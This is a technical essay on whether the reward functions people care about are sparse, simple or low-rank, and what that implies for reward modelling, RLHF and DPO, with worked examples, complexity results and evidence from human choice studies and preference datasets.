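# Are human-relevant reward functions sparse and simple, and what does that imply for reward modelling?

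## What do "sparse" and "simple" mean for a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the scores it receives. A *reward function* assigns a score to a state of the world, an action or, for a chatbot, a whole response. A higher score means a better outcome. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to every word that might come next.

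Engineers can usually write down the reward function for a game, but nobody knows how to write one for a helpful answer or a well-kept house. Researchers instead fit a *reward model*, a learned estimate of the reward function, to human judgements. Many of them assume that the rewards people care about are sparse or simple, and in particular simpler than the behaviour that earns them. Some conclude that a machine should learn the reward first and then how to act. The words "sparse" and "simple" cover at least four properties, and a reward function can easily have one and lack another.

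### Reward, policy and value in a corridor

For example, an agent (the program that acts) might start in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a goal in cell 5. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except that a step left from cell 1 hits the wall and leaves it in place. Entering cell 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step earns 0.

Going right every time is the best policy, but only because later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a *discount factor*, γ (here 0.9), for each step of delay. The *value function* gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a given cell onward if it follows the best policy. It is 1 in cell 4, 0.9 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 2 and 0.729 in cell 1. So the reward function is nonzero for only one step, while the value function takes a different value in each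 cell where the agent can act.

### From comparisons to a reward model

With language models the reward function is unknown, and the evidence about it usually comes as comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of chatbot answers. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer. People find such a choice much easier than writing an ideal answer, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

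The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a reward r and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting a reward model means searching for the function r that makes people's choices most probable. In practice, engineers take a language model already trained on a lot of text, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons.

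The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a question changes none of the predictions, so comparisons don't determine where zero is. Someone has to choose a zero point before a learned reward can be called sparse in the sense of "zero nearly everywhere". The model is also more a convenient assumption than an empirical finding about people. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, real preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and context, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number.

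Standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is *two-stage training*. Engineers first fit the reward model and freeze it. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model toward higher-scoring responses. The objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the language model as it was at the start of the second stage. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that moves far enough from the reference will produce bad responses that score well.

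*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues, who proposed it in 2023, noticed that the best policy under the penalised objective determines the reward that produced it, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO therefore puts the policy's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The trained policy still encodes an *implicit reward*, which is how much more probable it makes a response than the reference policy did, on a logarithmic scale. Both methods assume that a reward function lies behind people's choices, but DPO does not fit that function separately. One possible reason to fit it separately is a belief that rewards are simple.

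### Four properties

A reward is *state-sparse* if it is zero at nearly all states or time steps. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, complain that few of the many papers on sparse rewards define the term. They define reward density as the share of possible transitions (a state, an action and the state that follows) whose reward exceeds the base level, typically zero. The reward is sparse when that share is above zero but far below one. The corridor has eight transitions, two from each of cells 1 to 4, and one of them has a reward above the base level, so its density is 1/8. The definition sets no threshold, so it only lets us rank one task as sparser than another.

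Two-stage training produces a state-sparse reward that matters greatly in practice. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, but the reward model scores only the finished text. The reward is therefore zero at every token except the last. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes sparse rewards of this kind as "often natural to specify but difficult to learn from".

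A reward is *feature-sparse* if it depends on only k of the d available features, with k much smaller than d. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) give the example of someone who chooses a smartphone by price, camera and interface and ignores other features, such as place of manufacture. In their model, each option has d numerical features, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features with at most k nonzero weights. They state that a small set of factors usually drives human preferences in a given context. The smartphone example makes this claim plausible but does not measure how people choose.

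*Description complexity* comes closest to the everyday meaning of "simple". It is the length of the shortest program that computes the function, or the size of the smallest circuit that does. The corridor's reward needs about one line: return 1 if the next cell is 5, otherwise 0. The measure also applies to behaviour. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) defines the complexity of executing a policy from a given starting state in terms of the smallest program that can do it. Using the same measure for both makes it possible to claim that a reward is simpler than the policy it calls for. However, program length depends somewhat on the programming language, and no general procedure finds the shortest program.

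The remaining property describes a population. Rewards are *low-rank* across people if everyone's reward is a mixture of the same few components. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) writes this as P = WR, where P is a table with one row per person and one column per response. R lists the reward that each of B shared components gives to every response, and W lists the weight each person puts on each component. For a thousand people and a million responses, P has a billion entries. With five components, W and R together have about five million.

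*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes one user who prefers a formal reply to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A single reward fitted to both users averages their preferences and scores the two replies about equally, which suits neither person. One shared formality component can represent both users if its weight can be negative. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so it would need two components.

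Preferences can appear low-rank across people because the fitted model finds no individual differences that improve its predictions. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. The researchers fitted this model to PRISM and to Community Alignment, another collection of comparisons with the annotators identified. On Community Alignment, setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy on unseen comparisons by −0.0007, with an uncertainty of 0.0019. Personalisation gave no reliable gain on PRISM either, so one direction common to everyone predicted the choices as well as the personalised version did. These results don't establish that people agree. The method did recover an artificial preference signal planted in the PRISM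 data, raising accuracy from 0.54 to 0.83, but the researchers acknowledge that it could have missed weaker individual preferences or ones the features encode differently.

### How the properties come apart

Suppose a state consists of a hundred switches, each on or off, and the reward is 1 when an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. This function, called parity, has very low description complexity, because a short program can compute it by counting the switches that are on and checking whether the count is odd. But it is far from feature-sparse, because flipping any one of the hundred switches changes the reward. It is not state-sparse either, because half of all states have a reward of 1.

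A reward for a thousand randomly chosen combinations of the hundred switches is also extremely state-sparse, since fewer than one state in 10^27 is rewarded. But the combinations have no pattern, so a program for this reward essentially has to list them, which takes roughly 91,500 bits. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) uses similar "scattered" rewards as training tasks, giving a random weight to each of some number of randomly chosen states.

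Researchers may have to choose between the two senses within a single study. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes testing whether a policy looks as though it pursues a goal by measuring how well it fits the pattern of policies that are near-optimal for sparse rewards. These rewards are generated by choosing a fraction of states or transitions to reward and leaving the rest near zero. A footnote offers the alternative of drawing rewards from a distribution that favours simple ones. That would be quite a different test, because random placement produces mostly patternless lists of the kind just described, which a distribution that favours short programs would almost never produce.

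Dense rewards can be simple too. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, mention a reward that takes one value in one region of the world and another value everywhere else. This reward is easy to understand, even though it may be non-zero at every step. Jenner and Gleave also distinguish a reward with sparse output from one that depends on only a few features, and note that each suits a different way of displaying a reward to a human inspector.

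Low rank is also independent of sparsity and simplicity. If each of a hundred people cares about exactly one switch, and no two care about the same one, every individual reward is as feature-sparse as possible, but representing the population's rewards takes a hundred components. Conversely, if a thousand people share the same very complicated reward, their rewards have rank one.

### One set of preferences, several reward functions

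There is a further difficulty, and it affects state-sparsity most. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that many different reward functions call for the same best behaviour. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, called a *potential*, and replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s' with

R' = R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

This is *potential-based shaping*. Engineers use it to guide a learner, with a potential that is higher in more promising states.

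In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the goal, so its values in cells 1 to 5 are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 used to earn nothing and now earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3. The table gives the rewards for all eight transitions with this potential and with the value function as the potential.

| Move | Original reward | Potential = minus distance | Potential = value function |
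|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 (goal) | 1 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 into the wall | 0 | 0.4 | −0.073 |
| 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.154 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.171 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.190 |

Going right is the best policy in every column because the added terms cancel along any path. The agent gains a cell's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving, so only the potentials of the starting and final states affect the total for an episode. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when episodes end, the final state must have potential zero. Otherwise the leftover term can favour the wrong ending. In Grześ's example, a potential of 1,000 on a worthless final state makes it look better than one with a reward of 100. The corridor's goal has potential zero, so shaping by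 distance adds exactly 4 to the total from cell 1, whatever the agent does. Walking to the goal is worth 4.729 and pushing against the wall forever is worth 4, even though each push now gives a reward of 0.4.

Without this cancellation, a bonus can reward the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist earned a bonus for riding toward the goal and received no penalty for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling by a positive constant, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

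The three columns have densities of 1/8, 5/8 and 0 under Molinghen and Lenaerts's definition, with the base level kept at zero, even though the task and the behaviour it calls for are the same in each. The last column is an especially odd reward function because it amounts to the solution, giving zero for each correct move and a penalty for each mistake. Klassen notes in his slides that this potential makes the optimal value zero everywhere and learning easy. An agent with that reward needs to look only one step ahead, but whoever wrote the reward had to solve the task first.

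The end-of-text reward for language models also has a dense version. Chan and colleagues spread the final score over the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which set how much each token contributes to the model's output. They present this as potential-based shaping and conclude that the best policy stays the same. Grześ requires the potential to fall to zero at the end of the text, and theirs does not. Their conclusion still holds, because the token rewards add up to the original score, so adding them to that score doubles every response's total and leaves the ranking unchanged.

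State-sparsity therefore depends partly on how the preferences are written down. It is more useful to ask whether any equivalent reward is sparse, and Jenner and Gleave built a tool that searches for one by adjusting the potential. On a ten-by-ten grid with a single rewarded square, they added various kinds of shaping to the reward, including a random potential, and the tool recovered something close to the original. The tool was less successful with learned rewards. Reward models that they fitted to artificial comparisons, generated from the same one-square reward, still looked very noisy after the search. So a reward model's errors are not just shaping, and preferences that have a sparse description can produce a learned reward for which the search finds no sparse equivalent. Description complexity also depends on which equivalent reward is chosen, since a random potential adds an arbitrary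 number for every state and can make a one-line reward enormously long. It should therefore be measured by the shortest description among the equivalent rewards.

Whether a reward is feature-sparse depends on the choice of features. Parity depends on all hundred switches, but it depends on only one feature if we add "the number of switches on is odd" to the list. Similarly, a reward of 3x + 4y uses two features, but if we replace x and y with u = (3x + 4y)/5 and v = (4x − 3y)/5, the same reward is 5u and uses only one. Any weighted sum of features becomes one-sparse after a suitable rotation of the axes. The claim that people's rewards are feature-sparse therefore means nothing until someone specifies the features, and it is most convincing when they do so before looking at the preferences.

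This is not much of a problem for smartphones, because price and camera quality are listed on the box. For language models, the features are usually the network's internal activations, and Liu and colleagues list 768 of them for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. An individual activation need not correspond to a consideration a person would recognise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the features as fixed and known for simplicity. In practice, engineers often train the features together with the reward.

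Low rank is a more robust property, because the rank of the table P does not change when the responses are described differently. But Eldagla and colleagues point out that the components are not unique when weights can be positive or negative, because one can mix the shared components into new ones and adjust everyone's weights to match without changing anyone's reward. A good fit with five components is therefore not evidence that people hold five values, let alone that "honesty" or "brevity" is one of them.

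Arguments for learning the reward first depend on two claims. The first is empirical, that the rewards people care about are state-sparse, feature-sparse, short to describe or low-rank across people, given some reasonable choice of features and some reasonable choice among equivalent reward functions. The second is methodological, that if they are, a machine does better to fit a reward model before it learns a policy. The second claim could be false even if the first is true, for instance if a method such as DPO could exploit the same simplicity without building a reward model.

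## Why might a reward be simpler than the behaviour it calls for?

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the idea its best-known form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), a paper on inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. They argued that the reward function, rather than the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable ..." of a task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). These are three separate claims, and each depends on different conditions.

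The reward is more succinct if its shortest description is shorter than the best policy's. The reward's description can hardly be much longer, because we can turn any policy into a reward by giving 0 for the policy's own action and −1 for any other, much as in the last column of the corridor table. This adds about one line to the policy's description. Whether some reward is much shorter than the policy depends on the task. We also have to rule out empty rewards, such as zero everywhere, which is as short as possible but makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell treated this degeneracy as a key difficulty, and their algorithm chooses among candidate rewards partly by preferring small ones.

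"Robust" can mean that small errors in the reward do little damage. If a learned reward is never wrong by more than ε at any step, the discounted total it gives for any policy is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The policy that is best under the learned reward therefore falls short of the true best by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. But this guarantee requires the error to be small everywhere, including in situations that nobody has compared, and fitting a reward model to comparisons doesn't ensure that.

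A reward transfers to a changed environment only if it still describes what people want there. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy because even slight changes in the environment, such as noisier actions, affect how well a policy works. The argument holds for a reward written in terms of outcomes, but not for one that gives −1 for departing from an existing policy, because that reward only restates the policy.

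Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be defined by any Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a robot may serve either tea or coffee, but must serve the same drink morning and afternoon, and its state records only the time of day. The two matching days together earn the same total reward as the two mixed days, because each pair includes each drink once in the morning and once in the afternoon. So no Markov reward can rank both matching days above both mixed ones. Recording the morning's drink in the state solves the problem, as does scoring the whole day at once.

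### The maze

In a maze on a 20-by-20 grid, the reward could be 1 for reaching the goal, with a penalty for trying to pass through a wall. Specifying which of the 400 cells is the goal takes 9 bits, and the rest of the reward rule is a few lines of code. A policy written as a table lists one of four directions for each of the other 399 cells, which takes 798 bits.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze to make the same point about data. A machine can learn the reward from some examples of people preferring a path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall to one that doesn't. Learning the policy directly requires enough examples to rank the directions at every cell.

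The policy can also be written as a program that contains the goal, a map of the walls and a standard search routine, which together give the right direction from every cell. The same method works for any task that a computer can simulate, so the best policy for such a task never needs a description much longer than the reward, the environment and a planning routine combined. In the maze, the policy is longer than the reward because of the map, which needs up to one bit for each of the grid's 760 boundaries between neighbouring cells. The reward doesn't have to describe the walls, so it stays the same when a wall moves, even though the move may change dozens of directions in the table.

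If the agent instead faces a new maze each time and sees the map as part of the state, one short search program is the best policy for every maze. The policy's program is then almost as short as the reward's, but it can still take more computation to run. Checking whether a cell is the goal takes one comparison, while choosing the first step may require searching the whole grid.

Language models are in this second situation. Their environment is trivial, because each action just adds a token to the text. Ignoring the penalty for leaving the reference policy, "write the highest-scoring text" completely describes the best policy, so a program for that policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the reward. Any large gap between the two must be in the amount of computation they require.

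### A task where acting takes far more work than scoring

*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) presents a family of tasks in which the reward is simpler than the behaviour it calls for. The tasks are based on 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT problem has a set of on/off variables and a list of clauses. Each clause gives three settings, such as "x1 is on", and at least one of them must hold. The question is whether any combination of settings satisfies every clause.

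In Feng and Zhong's version, there are n variables and n clauses, and the state has three parts: the formula itself, the current settings and a counter. All variables start off. An episode runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses whether to give up or to try.
2. If it tries, it sets the first variable, then the second, and so on, one per step.
3. At the end it receives 1 if the settings satisfy the formula and 0 if they don't. An agent that gave up receives 0.5.

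For example, take three variables and these three clauses (the definition lets a clause repeat a setting to fill its three places):

- x1 is on
- x1 is off, or x2 is on
- x2 is off, or x3 is on

The first clause forces x1 on, which forces x2 on, which forces x3 on. Only one of the eight combinations works, and the best behaviour is to try and then switch everything on, for a reward of 1. If the third clause were instead "x2 is off, or x1 is off", no combination would work, and the best behaviour would be to give up immediately and take 0.5. This small change to the formula reverses the best first move but leaves the scoring rule the same.

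Feng and Zhong measured the work using circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The circuit for the reward looks up each setting that the formula mentions, combines the three in each clause with an OR gate, and combines all the clauses with an AND gate. A gate can take any number of inputs, so a longer formula makes this circuit wider but no deeper, and the number of gates grows only polynomially in n. The next state is just as easy to compute, because each step changes only one setting and the counter.

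The best first action is much harder to compute. Trying is right exactly when the formula has a solution, so any policy that always gets the first action right also solves 3-SAT. That makes the policy *NP-complete*. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time, and in P if a computer can answer it in polynomial time without a proof. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for one would give such a method for every problem in NP. For a hundred variables, checking one combination of values means looking at 300 settings, but there are about 10^30 combinations.

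This gap, like the one for mazes that the agent can see, is in computation rather than description length. A very short program can test every combination and give up if none works. The theorem is therefore not evidence that rewards have shorter descriptions than policies.

Feng and Zhong also extended the result to neural networks. In one pass, a network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the reward but, under a standard assumption, not the best policy. The same holds for transformers, the networks behind language models. A model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes, but a polynomial number of passes still takes only polynomial time, which isn't enough to solve 3-SAT unless P = NP.

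### Simple reward, simple policy, difficult value

Behaviour can be easy to compute even when its consequences are hard to foresee, as in Feng and Zhong's second family of tasks. In these tasks, the state contains a circuit whose gates have not yet been evaluated. At each step the agent picks a gate, and if that gate's inputs are known, the environment fills in its output. The reward is 1 when the final output is 1.

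A good policy for this task is easy to compute, because it only has to keep picking a gate whose inputs are known, which takes no foresight. The value function is harder to compute, because the value at the start depends on the circuit's final output, and finding that output means evaluating the circuit. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, which means that a computer can do it in polynomial time, but most theorists believe that doing the steps in parallel can't speed it up much. Neural networks with few layers work largely in parallel, so they are badly suited to this problem.

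The value function can't be substantially easier to compute than the policy, because if you know the value of every action, you only have to pick the action with the highest value. Feng and Zhong proved this for any task with a manageable number of actions. There is no such general proof of how hard the reward is to compute compared with either.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) had earlier measured complexity differently, in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, the state is a single number between 0 and 1. Action 0 doubles the number and keeps only the fractional part. Action 1 does the same, then adds a tiny amount, 2^(−H), and again keeps only the fractional part. Here H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. The reward is 1 when the number is at least a half and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for action 1.

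In binary, doubling the state shifts every digit one place to the left, and the reward is essentially the first digit. Action 1 changes a digit far to the right, which reaches the front later. For example, with H = 4 and the state 0.10110, the fifth digit is 0. Action 0 leads to 0.0110 and action 1 to 0.0111, so action 1 adds an extra reward a few steps later. The best policy takes action 1 whenever digit H + 1 is 0.

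This policy switches repeatedly between 0 and 1 as the state increases. It has 2^(H+1) pieces, or 2,048 when γ is 0.9, while the rule for the next state never has more than three pieces. Dong and colleagues also showed that even a policy that earns 92% of the best possible reward needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H, so a network of fixed depth would need exponential width.

But the policy is complicated only if we count its pieces. "Look at digit H + 1" is a one-line program, and a deeper network can produce many more pieces. Feng and Zhong objected that counting pieces lacks rigour and doesn't extend to other kinds of function. Dong and colleagues suggested that the agent needn't store the whole policy. If it plans k steps ahead each time it acts, and uses a learned value function only to estimate the reward beyond those steps, its behaviour can have 2^k times as many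 pieces as the value function.

### What the theorems assume

Dong and colleagues' result needs no unproved assumption, but Feng and Zhong's needs one if "NP-complete" is taken to mean "impossible for a small circuit". Their policy is as hard as 3-SAT, which is hard only if P ≠ NP, and that remains unproved. The neural-network version needs a slightly weaker assumption, that NP contains a problem that fixed-depth circuits can't compute even with majority-vote gates. This could be true even if P = NP.

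In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), which is slower growth than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. The refutation doesn't affect Feng and Zhong's theorem, because NP-completeness depends on how problems translate into one another and not on the speed of the best known algorithm. It also makes no practical difference to the example. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

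### Do the tasks people care about have this gap?

The theorems show that, for some tasks, the reward is much simpler than the behaviour it calls for. We need further evidence to conclude the same about the tasks people care about, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

The 3-SAT result is about getting every formula right. A trivial policy that always gives up earns 0.5 on every formula, which is at least half of the best possible reward, so the difficulty lies entirely in earning the rest. Many formulas are also easy, such as the three-variable ones above.

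The order can also be reversed. Feng and Zhong acknowledge that their hierarchy fails for some tasks, such as one with very complicated dynamics and zero reward, where any behaviour is optimal. Dong and colleagues mention a similar case, in which part of the state changes in an arbitrarily complicated way but doesn't affect the reward. Feng and Zhong think such tasks may be unusual in practice. That may be right about these examples, but the complexity in both is in the dynamics. Neither example covers tasks in which the reward itself is complicated.

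Feng and Zhong also ran experiments. They trained agents on four simulated bodies, including a humanoid and a four-legged "ant", then fitted neural networks of various sizes to the reward, the dynamics, the agent's policy and its value function. In every configuration, the networks' error was largest for the value function, smaller for the policy, and smallest for the dynamics and the reward. I put little weight on this as evidence about human preferences.

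Engineers wrote these rewards by hand as short formulas, so the rewards were simple from the start. The test also measured errors only in situations the trained agent visits, whereas a reward model has to score whatever a half-trained policy does.

Everyday cases also support the idea. The Gradient points out that people can easily tell whether a simulated figure is running properly, but could hardly write down the control signals that make it run. Swamy and colleagues treat Ng and Russell's argument as an instance of the *generation-verification gap*, the difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognising one. They also point out that the argument tacitly assumes the set of candidate rewards is much smaller than the set of candidate policies. But engineers usually build a language model's reward model from the same network as the policy. A simple true reward then helps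 only if training tends to find simple functions among the many that the network can represent.

The gap disappears when the agent makes a single choice among a few options. If the reward scores four pictures and the agent has to show one, the best policy is to show the picture with the highest score, which takes no planning. Swamy and colleagues used this reasoning to design some tests with two-word summaries and others in which the reward compares a summary with a stored reference, and so already contains a good answer. The number of options matters because, even if we call a whole essay a single choice, the agent still has to find it among an enormous number of possible texts.

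### When checking is the harder part

The general argument is that checking an answer is easier than producing one because producing it can require a search. Anyone who can recognise a good answer can produce one by proposing candidates and testing each, so the gap in difficulty is the work of that search (*Rubric Curriculum RL*, 2026). When a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check a proposal by comparing the two, so checking is never much harder than producing.

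This second step fails when there are many right answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of finding two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in more than how they are drawn. Producing such a pair is trivial, because we can give one graph more lines than the other, but checking whether an arbitrary pair differs in this way is much harder in general. Likewise, a policy needs only one good action in each situation, while a reward function has to score the bad and borderline actions as well.

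The evidence from mathematics mostly suggests that checking a solution is easier than producing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a graph that visit every point once. Small language models learned to tell valid round trips from invalid ones without learning to produce them. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult problems step by step, and their verdicts were compared with those of human annotators. The share of steps they judged accurately was consistently higher than the share they had got right. This is a weak test, though, because a model that approved every step would have made the two shares equal.

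For factual questions, models are less reliably better at checking answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, in experiments with invented facts, models recognised facts better than they recalled them, but only within a certain range of exposure during training. It also cites work on other tasks in which models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

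Even a proof can be hard for people to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI presented its attempts at a set of research-level problems in *First Proof submissions* and stated that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a version that a computer could check, but Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, called the first version he received "completely unreadable" (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, China Science Daily). A group is now preparing a proof that people can read in full. A short program can compute a reward for a proof being valid, but not for it helping people understand the problem.

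Research proposals are a clearer case where judging is the hard part. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a language model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Before any discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed an estimated 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussing the proposals in pairs, and keeping only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident in, raised this to 68%. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on which estimated human agreement is 77%. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time.

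These figures may understate what careful judges can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model couldn't search the web. Some of the disagreement came from misreading, but some was about whether a technique would work, which more reading might not settle.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. Three graduate students with reviewing experience compared a model's proposals with ones derived from published papers, and were unanimous on only 5–12% of the pairs. Three people choosing at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would be unanimous 11% of the time. When the alternatives were weaker proposals from simple prompting, the students were unanimous on 27–32% of the pairs. So judging is easier when the difference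 in quality is large, and a reward model that can tell bad work from good may still fail to tell good from excellent.

People also have to judge plans before their long-term effects are known. "The patient is healthy in ten years" is a simple reward that will be easy to check in ten years, but someone comparing two treatments today has to predict it. Their comparison measures their estimate of the value function, which is at least about as hard to compute as the policy, so a simple reward does little to make the judgement easier.

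## How many considerations drive people's judgements?

Machine-learning papers often assume feature-sparsity without measuring it. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare two-stage training with DPO and begin one of their conclusions with "In the belief that real-world rewards are often simple or sparse". They support this belief with the smartphone example from Yao and colleagues and a remark from research on recommender systems that "only a few factors determine a user's preference for a movie". Such recommender systems use low-rank models, so the remark is about low rank rather than feature-sparsity. The only measurement they cite is of how few internal network features a reward model needs, which is a different quantity from the number of considerations people have.

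More direct evidence comes from experiments on how people choose and from analyses of the comparisons that engineers use to train language models.

### Deciding on one cue at a time

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that people often decide for a single reason. Their best-known rule, *take-the-best*, answers questions such as which of two German cities is larger:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose that one.
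2. Otherwise, compare the cities on the most reliable cue you have, such as whether each has a team in the top football league.
3. If the cities differ on that cue, choose the one it favours and stop.
4. If they don't differ, move on to the next most reliable cue, such as whether each has a university.

On data about German cities, this rule predicted about as well as multiple regression, which uses a weighted sum of all the cues.

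But take-the-best isn't feature-sparse. With four yes-or-no cues, the rule gives the same answers as a weighted sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A city with only the first cue scores 8 and a city with the other three scores 7, so the first cue settles every comparison in which the cities differ on it. All four weights are nonzero, even though only one cue decides each comparison. Someone could therefore give only one reason for each choice and still have a reward function with many features.

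How well the rule works also depends on what people are judging. A large city tends to have both a university and a good football team, so once we know about one, the other adds little information about the city's size. Advocates say such rules are accurate because the environment has regularities like this one. So the rule's accuracy is stronger evidence about cities than about what people care about.

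Choosing an apartment is closer to expressing a real preference. Todd (2005) cites a study by Saad and Russo in which people looking for an apartment had 25 cues available and were content to choose after checking six. The study measured how many cues people checked, which may be fewer than the number they care about. For example, someone who never asks about damp would still mind living with it.

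Economists face the same ambiguity in choice experiments, where people choose between options described by attributes such as the price and duration of a journey. Some people's choices don't depend on one of the attributes, which economists call *attribute non-attendance*. These people may not care about the attribute, or they may be ignoring it to save effort.

Xavier Gabaix's sparsity-based model of bounded rationality, from 2014, shows how saving effort can produce sparse choices by itself. In a simplified version, a person gives each attribute a share of attention m between 0 and 1. Paying less than full attention leads to worse choices, at a cost of ½(1 − m)²Λ, where Λ measures how much the attribute matters to the decision. Attention also costs effort, κm. The total cost is lowest at

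m = max(0, 1 − κ/Λ).

Suppose κ = 1 and an apartment has 25 attributes, three with Λ = 4 and 22 with Λ = 0.8. The three large attributes each get 0.75 of full attention and the other 22 get none, so the person's choices depend on only those three. Yet ignoring the 22 small attributes causes a total loss of 8.8, compared with 6 for ignoring the three large ones. If attention becomes easier and κ falls to 0.4, all 25 attributes affect the choice, though the person's preferences haven't changed. If people behave as the model assumes, a reward model fitted to hurried judgements will look sparser than one fitted to careful judgements.

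### Readable features in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched for the considerations behind seven collections of preference data. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, and analysed the rest in four steps:

1. They turned each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and subtracted one response's embedding from the other's.
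2. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on these differences. This is a small network that approximates each difference using a few features from a fixed set. Each collection had 32 features, of which about four were active for any one pair.
3. A language model looked at pairs in which a feature was strongly active and wrote a short description of it. A second model checked the description against other pairs.
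4. They estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

The table gives some of the features they found. LMArena is a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, and HH-RLHF is a collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Collection | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) | Share of the data with the feature |
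|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
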